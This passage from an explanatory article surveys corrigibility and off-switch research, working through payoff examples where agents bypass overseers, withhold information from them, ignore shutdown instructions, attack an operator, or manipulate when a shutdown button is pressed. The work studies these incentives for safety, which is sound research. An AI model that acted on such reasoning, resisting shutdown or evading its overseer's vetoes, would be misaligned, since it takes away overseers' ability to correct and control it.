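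| Overseer's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always asks. An overseer with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from saying yes, so they refuse. An overseer with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they agree. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

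Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The overseer gives the same answers as before, but the average payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well.

The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0. An overseer who is always asked has to refuse this code because they can't tell it apart from code that would crash the computer. They also agree to legacy code on version 2.0, where it fails. The overseer is therefore always wrong about legacy code, even though they reason correctly, so the agent has no use for their answer when deciding whether to run it.

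The agent still needs the overseer for modern code. If it made every decision alone, it would expect 1 from running legacy code and 0 from modern code, for an average of 1/2. Garber and colleagues describe acting without asking as disabling the off switch, but a one-round game can't distinguish a single bypass from permanent removal.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

In the file-deletion game, each player knows something the other doesn't. Whether the agent should defer is a simpler question when only one player has information to add. A player's observations are *redundant* if they provide no information about the state beyond what the other player's observations provide. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observations are redundant, it can always defer without lowering the best average payoff. If the overseer's observations are redundant, the agent never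 needs to defer.

Suppose the overseer could also see which type of code the agent had. The agent could then ask every time and leave every decision to the overseer, who would allow exactly the code that works, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the agent could see the version number instead, it could get the same average payoff by making every decision itself.

The better-informed side doesn't have to know everything. A drone that receives only a blurred copy of its operator's camera feed can leave the decision to the operator, even though neither can see behind the launcher. In the original game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the overseer knows their own preferences and the agent has no information to add, so the agent can always defer if the overseer is perfectly rational.

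Less reassuringly, the result also shows that an agent loses nothing by never asking its overseer again once it has learned everything relevant that the overseer knows, including what the overseer wants.

### A better-informed overseer

The agent defers more if the overseer learns everything the agent knows, but a smaller improvement in the overseer's information can make the agent defer less.

Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file-deletion game. The overseer now has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the agent has code of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

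| Overseer's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 1, either type of code loses on average, so they refuse. If it is a 2, they agree. The agent does best by asking about both types, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the overseer could see the full number and the agent still asked every time, an overseer with version 1.1 would agree, because −2 and +3 average +1/2. An overseer with version 1.0 would still refuse. The average payoff would rise to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6.

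But the agent can do better by running code A without asking and asking only about code B, which gives an average of (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. The overseer is now wrong about code A on both older versions, refusing it on 1.0, where it works, and agreeing to it on 1.1, where it doesn't. The second digit has made the overseer's answers more useful for code B and less useful for code A.

An overseer who insisted on being asked every time would still gain from seeing the second digit, because 7/6 is more than 1. Keeping control of code A would lower the average payoff by 1/6, which may be acceptable. The result doesn't imply that overseers are better off knowing less.

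### A less-informed agent

Giving the agent less information to keep it dependent on its overseer can also backfire. In another of the paper's examples, an agent fixes bugs for a programmer without knowing whether the programmer is a novice or an expert, which are equally likely. The code is also equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. The agent sometimes introduces new bugs, which is worse for an expert whose code was nearly clean.

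| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

The programmer doesn't know how many bugs there are. When asked, novices agree and experts refuse. An agent that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs does best by asking when there are few or some and going ahead when there are many. This policy produces every gain in the table and none of the losses, so its average is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6.

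Suppose the agent can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many". It then stops asking about the cases with some bugs, even though the expert's refusal was useful there, and asks only when there are few. If it asked in the other cases, every expert would refuse, although the fix is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = +1/2 to them on average. Going ahead without asking in those cases gives an overall average of 10/6, compared with 9/6 if it asked every time.

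### Limited messages

If the problem is that each side lacks what the other knows, they could tell each other. Garber and colleagues let each side send one message from a fixed list, without penalty, before the agent moves. If the agent's list is long enough to describe everything it might have seen, it can always defer. If the overseer's list is long enough to describe everything the overseer might have seen, the agent never needs to defer. Shorter lists have less predictable effects.

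An example adapted from the paper's full version has three plans, which only the agent can tell apart, and four situations, which only the overseer can tell apart. All twelve combinations are equally likely. The payoff of 1.5 is slightly higher than in the paper, because the paper's numbers leave two of the agent's policies tied.

| Situation | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
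| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the agent can't send any information, it does best by always asking. The overseer agrees only in situation 4, and the average payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.

If the agent can choose between two messages, it uses one for plan 1 and the other for plan 2, because confusing these plans would be very harmful. It runs plan 3 without asking, which loses at most 1. The average rises to 39.5/12, or about 3.29. If it asked about all three plans, two would have to share a message, and the average would be 39/12 = 3.25. With a third message, the agent can name every plan, so it goes back to always asking, for an average of about 3.46.

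In this example, a little communication therefore reduces deference, but a little more restores it. In the paper's version, plan 3 can be as likely as you want, so an agent with two messages might hardly ever ask.

Restricting what the overseer can tell the agent doesn't reliably make the agent defer more either. In the paper's example, the overseer sees a number from 1 to 4, the agent sees one of five letters, and all twenty combinations are equally likely.

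| Agent sees | Overseer sees 1 | Overseer sees 2 | Overseer sees 3 | Overseer sees 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | −30 | +10 | −30 |
| A | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| B | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| C | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

Suppose the overseer can tell the agent whether the number is in the lower or upper half. The agent always asks when it sees X. If the number is 1 or 2, it acts without asking on A, asks on B and switches itself off on C and D. If the number is 3 or 4, it acts without asking on C, asks on D and switches itself off on A and B. Together, the agent and the overseer collect every gain and avoid every loss, for an average of 26/20 = 1.3.

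Without the overseer's message, the agent asks only when it sees X, and the average falls to 20/20 = 1. It asks in 20% of cases, down from 40% with the message, and switches itself off in the other 80%. It never bypasses the overseer, which it did in 20% of cases with the message. An agent that defers less is therefore not always harder to control, and someone who cares mainly about preventing bypasses might prefer the agent without the message.

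### Why information never lowers the total

In every example so far, adding information or messages raised the average payoff, even when it made the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues prove that such additions can never lower the average payoff if both sides use their best policies. The two can still achieve any payoff they could before, because an overseer who has learned the second digit can ignore it and an agent with an extra message need not use it.

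New information lets the agent and the overseer distinguish cases that they previously had to treat alike. They may then be able to choose better when to carry out the action, which can require the agent to ask the overseer more or less often.

The proof depends on who has the information. Suppose there are two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and an action is worth +2 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. If the overseer sees one number and the agent sees the other, the best average they can achieve is 3/4. If the overseer learns only whether the numbers differ, and the agent learns nothing, the average is 1. Together they know less in the second case, but the overseer knows the one fact that determines whether the action is good. Giving an overseer a short summary of what bears on the decision may therefore help more than giving it half of the raw data.

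### Overseers who learn nothing from a request

Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair of policies can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method finds the best pair quickly in all large cases. They therefore also consider an overseer who looks only at their own observation and infers nothing from the fact that the agent asked. The results of the examples with three operating systems and with buggy code still hold, because the overseer gives the same answers either way.

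With an overseer like this, however, extra information can lower the payoff. Suppose an action is worth +1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2, it is worth +2 if the agent sees A and −3 if the agent sees B. The three situations are equally likely, and so are A and B. An overseer who can identify the situation agrees only in situation 1, since the action is worth −1/2 on average in situation 2. The average payoff is therefore 1/3.

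Suppose the overseer now sees less and can tell only whether the situation is 3. They agree in the other two situations, because the average payoff there is +1/4. The agent then asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the average payoff rises to 1/2.

An assistance agent could therefore have a reason to hide information from its overseer in order to get them something they want. An overseer with better information could get the same 1/2 if they understood that the agent asks only when it has seen A. The incentive comes from a weakness in the overseer's judgement, their failure to learn from the agent's request, and better information makes that weakness more harmful.

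*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where the same weakness stops an agent from reporting a danger. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so they expect the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

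If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request would be enough to make them stop the grab. The robot doesn't know how much this operator minds damage, but asking would be worthwhile if it put the chance that they mind above 100/840, or 12%. In the example, it puts that chance at 50%. An operator who learned nothing from requests would also stop the grab if they already put the chance of a hazard above 34%.

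Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could also cancel the grab, and was confident enough about what the operator would want, it wouldn't need to persuade anyone. The example does show that when an agent asks about everything, its requests carry no warning, so the overseer needs some other way to find out which ones matter. Tong suggests making requests rare enough to be informative.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead ranks deference above success at the task, so the agent waits for its overseer regardless of what either side knows. In the file-deletion game, an agent that couldn't describe its code would average 1 by waiting, instead of 7/4. But Nayebi's agent can send messages, and it also ranks truthfulness above the task. If it told the overseer which type of code it had, always waiting would give an average of 2.

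### An agent with a different goal

These results about information all assume that the agent and the overseer want the same thing. Suppose the agent in the file-deletion game instead scores a point whenever its code runs, whatever happens to the computer. It would run both types of code without asking, and the overseer's average payoff would be (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1/2, less than the 1 the overseer would get if the agent always asked.

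An assistance agent also runs legacy code without asking, so the overseer can't tell from a single bypass which kind of agent they have. They can learn more from how the agent handles modern code, because only the assistance agent asks before doing something that might crash the computer.

Messages from the fixed-goal agent would be worthless, because it would describe all its code as compatible and an overseer who understood its goal would ignore them. The guarantee that information can't lower the payoff also doesn't apply, because the agent and the overseer no longer share a payoff.

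For a fixed-goal agent, the overseer's information matters only if it changes the chance of a stop. In the file-deletion game, an overseer who is always asked refuses half of the time, whether or not they can see the type of code. Seeing the type greatly improves their decisions but doesn't change the agent's motive for escaping them. In the game with three versions, seeing the second digit reduces the overseer's refusals from two thirds of cases to one third. This would give a fixed-goal agent less reason to bypass the overseer, although it leads an assistance agent to bypass them more often.

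Many agents may fall somewhere between these two kinds. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let the agent and the overseer have different rewards, but require a common measure that tracks both. When only one of them changes its behaviour, its expected reward must change by exactly as much as the common measure does. Under this condition, and assuming that asking is a burden, they prove that if an agent gains by acting more independently, the overseer will be no worse off. They treat the condition as something for designers to build in, through penalties and by setting how burdensome asking is, so an arbitrary agent may not meet it.

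In another experiment, set in a small grid world with pools of lava, the overseer knew only which moves would lead into lava, not where the agent was going. When asked, the overseer picked a safe move at random. The agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached its destination without entering the lava. An overseer that understands little of a task can still prevent accidents if it can recognise the danger and the agent asks for help.

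An agent that shares its overseer's payoff may still not do everything the overseer would want because, as Garber and colleagues point out, a payoff function may leave out some of people's preferences. For example, an overseer might value having a say, and the 7/4 in the file-deletion game doesn't include that. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. The examples prove that more information for the overseer can reduce deference, but not that it usually does. They also don't cover repeated decisions, or requests that take up the overseer's time.

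### More than one agent

If several agents are at work, each may also be unsure what the others will do. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to the undersea cable network. Each system can act at once, wait for its own government's approval or switch itself off. Its payoff depends on what the other system does:

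| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting is better than acting, so each system would defer if it were alone. If both are on and both wait, neither can gain by switching on its own. The same is true if both act, though each then gets 3 instead of 6. A system that thinks the other will wait with probability x expects 6x + 2(1 − x) from waiting and 4x + 3(1 − x) from acting, so it should wait only if x is above 1/3. Even if each government has an excellent overseer, its system could act without asking because it expects the rival system to do so.

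The two systems in this example compete. Agrawal and colleagues also analyse two agents that share a payoff and have an overseer who makes random errors. If the combined value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values, an agent that would defer alone also defers alongside the other. Even a small interaction between the actions can change this.

Suppose an agent's beliefs about the value of its action have a standard deviation of 1, and its overseer's noise β is also 1. With no other agent involved, it defers as long as the action's expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it defers at 0.4. Now suppose a second agent can also act, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the second agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55 on average, and the first agent bypasses the overseer.

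If the overseer knew the value of every combination and always chose the best one available, neither agent could lose by waiting. The agents in the shared-payoff game bypass their overseer because the overseer makes errors, and an error rate that an agent would accept when working alone can be too high when it works alongside another agent.

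## What the agent learns about the overseer over time

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the agent has no further use for what it learns from the overseer's answer. An agent that works with the same overseer for months can compare hundreds of answers to work out what the overseer wants and how often they make mistakes. As its knowledge grows, it learns less from each new veto and has less reason to accept one it disagrees with.

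### Learning from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an overseer who gives orders and an agent that decides whether to follow them. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a car choosing a route might be the journey time and the toll. The overseer knows the weights, but the agent has to infer them from the orders. The overseer sometimes orders the wrong action, with the same kind of noise β as in the off-switch game.

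Milli and colleagues measured an agent's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the average extra reward it gets compared with following every order. If the agent's model of the overseer is accurate, the best possible agent's autonomy advantage is never negative. They also proved that this agent is blindly obedient if and only if the overseer is perfectly rational, meaning that the overseer always orders the best action.

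A simpler example shows how the advantage grows. Suppose the agent faces the same choice between two actions every day, has no idea at first which is better, and knows that the overseer orders the better one 80% of the time. It obeys the first order. On the third day, it follows the majority of the three orders it has received, which makes it right 89.6% of the time. Eventually it is almost always right, and it disobeys the one order in five that is wrong.

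An overseer who is right only 60% of the time provides weaker evidence, so the agent learns more slowly. Its advantage on the third day is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 with the better overseer. In the long run, however, its advantage reaches 40 points, compared with 20, and it ignores two orders in five.

Simulations with ten actions and ten features produced the same pattern. The agent's obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. With a more erratic overseer, the agent's advantage rose more slowly but ended higher. An overseer with poor judgement therefore keeps some authority while the agent is still learning and loses more of it later. The agent has no reason to remove the overseer in this model, because it can ignore any order without penalty.

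### When the agent misjudges a good overseer

All this assumes that the agent's model is accurate. The best possible agent combines the orders with its prior beliefs about the weights, so if it thinks the overseer is more erratic than they are, it holds on to those beliefs for too long. Milli and colleagues also studied a simpler agent that ignores its prior beliefs and chooses the weights that make the orders most likely. A wrong estimate of β doesn't change this agent's behavior, because it multiplies all the weights by the same number and so doesn't affect how the agent ranks the actions. The simpler agent is also at least as obedient to the overseer's first order as any other agent that acts on estimated weights.

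A missing feature does more damage. Suppose a car can take a fast, free route, a slow, expensive one, or one exactly halfway between them in both time and toll. No weighting of time and toll makes the middle route better than both of the others. The overseer may have a good reason to order the middle route, such as avoiding a school, but an agent that considers only time and tolls will never follow the order, however often the overseer repeats it.

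In the simulations, agents with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a blindly obedient agent would have. Agents with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. So if designers are unsure what matters to the overseer, it is safer to include too many features than too few.

Milli and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to test whether its model is missing features. The agent obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their experiment) and checks whether it would have followed each one had it been the first order it received. An agent whose model has all the relevant features should nearly always follow a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing. In that case, the agent stays obedient permanently. When features were missing,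 this agent did better than one without the test. Milli and colleagues concluded that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### Fully updated deference

An agent can have a reason to resist its overseer before it has finished learning. This is the main point of Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which criticises the idea that uncertainty about its goal will make an agent accept shutdown.

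Suppose the agent has narrowed the overseer's goal to two equally likely possibilities. A compromise would achieve 50% of what is possible under either one. If the agent shuts down, people will pursue the right goal and achieve 60%, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the agent could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and achieve 100%. If it failed to learn this, it could still choose the compromise. Staying on is therefore better than shutting down if the agent has more than a 20% chance of learning which goal is right.

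This chance would have to be above 80% if people could achieve 90% without the agent. So the agent's willingness to shut down depends on how well people can manage alone and how well they judge its proposals.

Convincing the agent that it can't learn any more doesn't solve the problem. The agent accepts shutdown only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right goal, in which case it can learn the goal by watching them. Arbital points out that an agent with some uncertainty it can't resolve will average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal.

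The overseer's fate afterwards depends on what the agent has learned to want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to keep people alive. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

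### Is a fully informed agent dangerous?

The obvious reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need their vetoes and does no harm by ignoring them. Stuart Russell defended a version of this view in an exchange, published by Astral Codex Ten, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. Russell argued that the paperclip agent could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. In his view, if the agent instead learned a goal that differed from the true one by 0.1%, so that people still got 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be far better off than they could make themselves.

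Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, and that its best estimate at that point could still be disastrously wrong. He accepted that a correct rule for learning human values would produce an agent that people could safely leave in charge. But if the designers had made a mistake in the rule, the agent would not let them fix it.

They disagree mainly about whether the agent can end up wrong in a way that nobody can correct. Russell is right that full knowledge is harmless if the agent's beliefs are correct, but an agent that is certain and wrong has just as much reason to ignore a veto as one that is certain and right.

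### Errors that no overseer can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through cases of this kind. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for the games in which an assistance agent learns what a person wants. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a cautious action and a bold one. The overseer is equally likely to like or hate the bold action, and the agent learns which from the overseer's orders. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the agent's reward function.

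| | Overseer likes the bold action | Overseer hates it |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the cautious action | 1 | 1 |
| True value of the bold action | 2 | −50 |
| Value of the bold action to the faulty agent | 2 | 54 |

The faulty agent expects a payoff of at least 2 from the bold action, so it takes that action whatever the overseer orders. In the 5% of cases where the overseer hates the action, the loss is 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The average is −1.05 even if the overseer always gives the right order and the agent follows it whenever the code is correct.

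Letting the agent shut down partway through the bold action makes no difference. The faulty agent expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the instruction to shut down. Although the agent knows that the overseer in this example is almost perfectly rational, it still behaves like an agent with a fixed goal.

Programmers could instead force the agent to obey any shutdown instruction. The overseer can then order the cautious action and tell the agent to shut down if it starts the bold one. A working agent gets 1 and a faulty one gets 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal by a route that bypasses the off switch, it will take that route to avoid obeying the overseer's occasional wrong instructions. An error rate below one in a hundred decisions is enough to create this incentive.

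Carey also tried rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large enough reward makes even a working agent shut down, so it does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the agent expects to gain by continuing, the result depends on whether avoiding the switch takes a little effort or brings a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

The test that Milli and colleagues proposed would not catch every error either. In another of Carey's examples, the agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The overseer always orders the good one, so the agent predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the agent would permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

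The errors in Carey's examples are simple, and testing might catch a reversed sign. But the theorems about assistance agents require the agent's prior beliefs and reward function to be right, and an off switch is most useful when they are wrong. Carey therefore called for a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the agent is badly wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module.

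### Corrections that teach the agent too little

An agent can also misread its overseer even when its code has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from four blocks. The person wants either a wide shape or a tall one, and two blocks are already in a stack. The next block has to go at the side for the wide shape, but it can go at the side or on top for the tall one.

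Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape. Someone who wanted it would certainly put the next block at the side, while someone who wanted the tall shape would do so half the time. If the person puts the block at the side, the robot's estimate rises only to 33%, so it adds the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts the block on top, the robot becomes certain they want the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore gets the tall one whichever move they make.

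The robot makes this mistake because it interprets the person's move as if they were building alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot instead assume people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would then put a block on top, because that move could not mean anything else, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that they want the wide one. In games like this, the robot can identify the right goal from a single move. But if the person isn't trying to send a signal, the robot may read too much into an ordinary move.

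### Repeated rounds, mistakes and the burden of asking

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave relaxed three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the overseer makes no mistakes, and that asking the overseer carries no penalty. In their version, the agent can also do nothing for a round, and the overseer can tell it to shut down but can't force it to.

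The first example has 100 rounds and two possible actions. The agent proposes one action, and the overseer tells it to shut down. The agent would obey in a one-round game, but here it has 99 rounds left and still knows nothing about the other action. If that action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round, staying on to ask about it is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. So the agent ignores the instruction, does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the other action.

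The remedy is to let the overseer say "wait" as well as "shut down". An overseer who knows that the other action is good will say "wait". "Shut down" then means that neither action is worth taking, so the agent has no reason to disobey. This works only if the overseer knows what else the agent could usefully do. If the agent has thought of an action that the overseer hasn't, it may have the same reason as before to disobey.

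Repetition also makes the overseer's mistakes matter more. Freedman and Gleave consider an overseer who wrongly says "shut down" to 10% of good plans. If each mistake blocked only one action, an agent with 100 good actions would complete 90. If each shutdown is final, it will complete only about nine on average before a mistake ends its work. An agent that is confident in its plans therefore has much more reason to ignore a final shutdown than a veto of one action. Freedman and Gleave add that overseers will probably make more mistakes when judging long and complicated plans.

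One proposal is for the overseer to approve only plans in which the agent asks before each small step, because small steps are easier to judge. One commenter objected that small steps can still be hard to understand. For example, if the agent asked for approval of each bit it sent over the internet, people would have no idea what they were approving. A co-author of the proposal agreed that choosing the right size of step is an unsolved problem.

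The same commenter thought the post put too much emphasis on the overseer's rationality. An overseer who makes many mistakes causes few problems if the agent knows exactly what kind of mistakes they make, but an agent with the wrong model of its overseer may misread even good instructions. In another comment, Gleave gave the example of an agent that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are reluctant to admit to such a plain taste.

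Asking before every step also takes the overseer's time. Few people would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug. An agent that accounts for this burden will sometimes act without asking, but it will still shut down if the overseer tells it to. Freedman and Gleave think such an agent may be more desirable than one that always asks, but they are unsure whether to call it corrigible.

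They also argue that the failures in their examples are fairly mild, because the agents usually wait or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out a plan that the overseer has just rejected. This seems right when the agent understands its overseer, because a rejection is then good evidence that the plan is bad. The argument doesn't apply to Carey's faulty agent, which carries out the rejected plan and loses 50. Waiting isn't always safe either. In Astral Codex Ten, Russell gave the example of an agent that might be blocking a railway line while it watched and learned.

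### An agent and an overseer who learn together

If asking and checking both take effort, the agent has to learn when to ask and the overseer has to learn when to check. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the overseer chooses whether to check or trust the agent. The overseer can change what happens only if the agent asks and the overseer checks.

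In the lava experiment, stepping into lava loses 50 points, and asking and looking lose 0.1 each. If the agent's next step would certainly take it into lava, asking is worthwhile as long as the overseer looks more than 0.2% of the time. If the step has only a 1% chance of ending in lava, the overseer has to look more than 20% of the time. An overseer who rarely pays attention can therefore teach an agent to stop asking about unlikely dangers.

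Once the agent stops asking, the overseer has no reason to look, because looking only has an effect when the agent asks. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, even though both would be better off if the agent asked and the overseer looked. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, there is also one with as little oversight as possible, but this doesn't guarantee that every agent and overseer will find it.

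In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the agent and the overseer did find good arrangements. In the lava world, the agent at first asked, and the overseer looked, about half of the time, and both rates ended at 28%. The researchers then trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on office and household tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On tasks they had not seen in training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer looked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

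These results show that an agent can learn to ask selectively, but the conditions were favourable. The overseer was a model that learned alongside the agent and shared its reward, and it couldn't get bored. The designers also decided in advance which steps were risky, so the agent didn't have to work out what mattered to the overseer.

### Agents that would rather not know

Much of the case for assistance agents assumes that an agent is always willing to learn from its overseer if learning is free. Neth argues that some rational agents would refuse. Good's theorem about free information applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly.

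Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. An agent that follows one may avoid information because it might be misleading. Suppose such an agent runs a power station and can either carry on, which is worth 0, or stop for maintenance. Stopping gains 10 if a part is worn and loses 30 if it isn't, and the part is equally likely to be worn or not. An engineer who is right 90% of the time offers free advice. If the agent asks and follows the advice, it has a 45% chance of gaining 10, a 50% chance of getting 0 and a 5% chance of losing 30. Asking has an expected utility of 3, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would ask.

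A cautious agent might instead start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Asking is then worth

−30 + 0.95² × 30 + 0.45² × 10 = −0.9

This is less than 0, so the agent carries on without asking. If it heard the engineer recommend stopping, it would value stopping at −30 + 0.9² × 40 = 2.4 and would stop. It therefore has a reason to avoid hearing the advice. It would ask an engineer who was always right, so here too the agent avoids the overseer because of their poor judgement.

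An agent may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating takes too much computation in many realistic problems, and Neth points out that any chance of error, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. So nobody can guarantee that such agents will always want to learn, though those situations may be rare and may seldom involve an off switch.

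### Turning off because the overseer wants it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that accepts shutdown for a different reason. In an essay also called *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), the agent does what its overseer currently wants, rather than trying to work out and pursue their long-term values. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because that is what they want, even if the press gives it no information about whether its plan was good.

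Such an agent would need to know very little about its overseer, because predicting that people want a machine to turn off when they press "off", or that they don't want it to lie to them, is much easier than learning everything they value. Further learning should improve these predictions, so it would not weaken the agent's deference in the way Arbital describes. The agent would also turn off for an overseer with poor judgement, so it would accept wrong vetoes that an assistance agent might ignore.

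Christiano contrasted agents that care about the overseer's current wishes with agents that accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term values. An agent that relies on shared values may become the overseer's adversary if it is even slightly wrong about them. An agent that cares about the overseer's current wishes can know that its picture of them is imperfect and that the overseer would want it to improve that picture. Christiano therefore expected small errors to shrink over time, as long as the agent started out close enough to what the overseer wanted.

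This depends on the agent still predicting the overseer's wishes correctly in situations unlike those it trained on. Yudkowsky worried that an agent might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave unexpectedly once it became more capable. Christiano thought the agent's way of reasoning would make this less likely, but accepted that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of learning.

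## Agent designs that do not depend on a competent overseer

Christiano's agent turns off because its overseer wants it to, so it still has to predict what the overseer wants. Other researchers have tried to change what an agent gains or loses from being stopped, so that it has no reason to resist even an overseer who uses the off switch badly. Five such proposals remove at least part of the motive for attacking the overseer, but each still relies on the competence of either the overseer or someone else.

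### Utility indifference

Utility indifference compensates the agent for being stopped. Soares and colleagues start with one utility function for the agent's normal task, Uₙ, and another that rewards shutting down, Uₛ. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent gets Uₙ. If somebody does, it gets Uₛ plus a correction term, which depends on the agent's earlier action a:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

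The first part gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so the chance of a press does not affect its calculations.

Suppose the drone's operator vetoes three strikes in ten at random. With the correction, a veto brings the drone the same 10 points as a strike, so waiting for the order is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. Killing the operator still uses up a missile, which leaves 9. The comparison would be the same if the operator vetoed nine strikes in ten. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. It still shuts down when someone does, because nothing it does afterwards can change f.

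The same result means the agent won't give up anything to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose adding a stop function would delay the work and lose the agent 0.1 points, while machinery that kept running after a shutdown would lower Uₛ by 1,000. The agent leaves the stop function out, because f rises by 1,000 and offsets the drop in Uₛ.

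Similarly, the operator's ability to stop the drone gives it no reason to attack or spare them. The drone would destroy the communications tower if doing so gave it a slightly clearer shot, worth a hundredth of a point. An overseer who can't protect their own equipment therefore needs someone else to protect it.

### When stops coincide with good or bad news

The agent maximises its average utility over the cases where nobody presses the button, so it ignores how often people press it, but the circumstances in which they press it still affect its choices. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm,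 as if pressing the button prevented the bad luck. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead plan to do something destructive on tails so that its programmers would press it, and an easily alarmed overseer would serve the same purpose as the arm.

The opposite pattern gives the drone a motive to remove the operator again. Suppose half of the missile sites are worth 16 points to the drone and half are worth 4, and it can't tell in advance which kind it will find. An operator who vetoes half of the strikes at random leaves an average of 10 for the rest, so the drone has no reason to attack. But if the 16-point sites are all in towns, and the operator vetoes those, the average for the rest is 4. Killing the operator is then better for the drone, because it gives 10 − 1 = 9.

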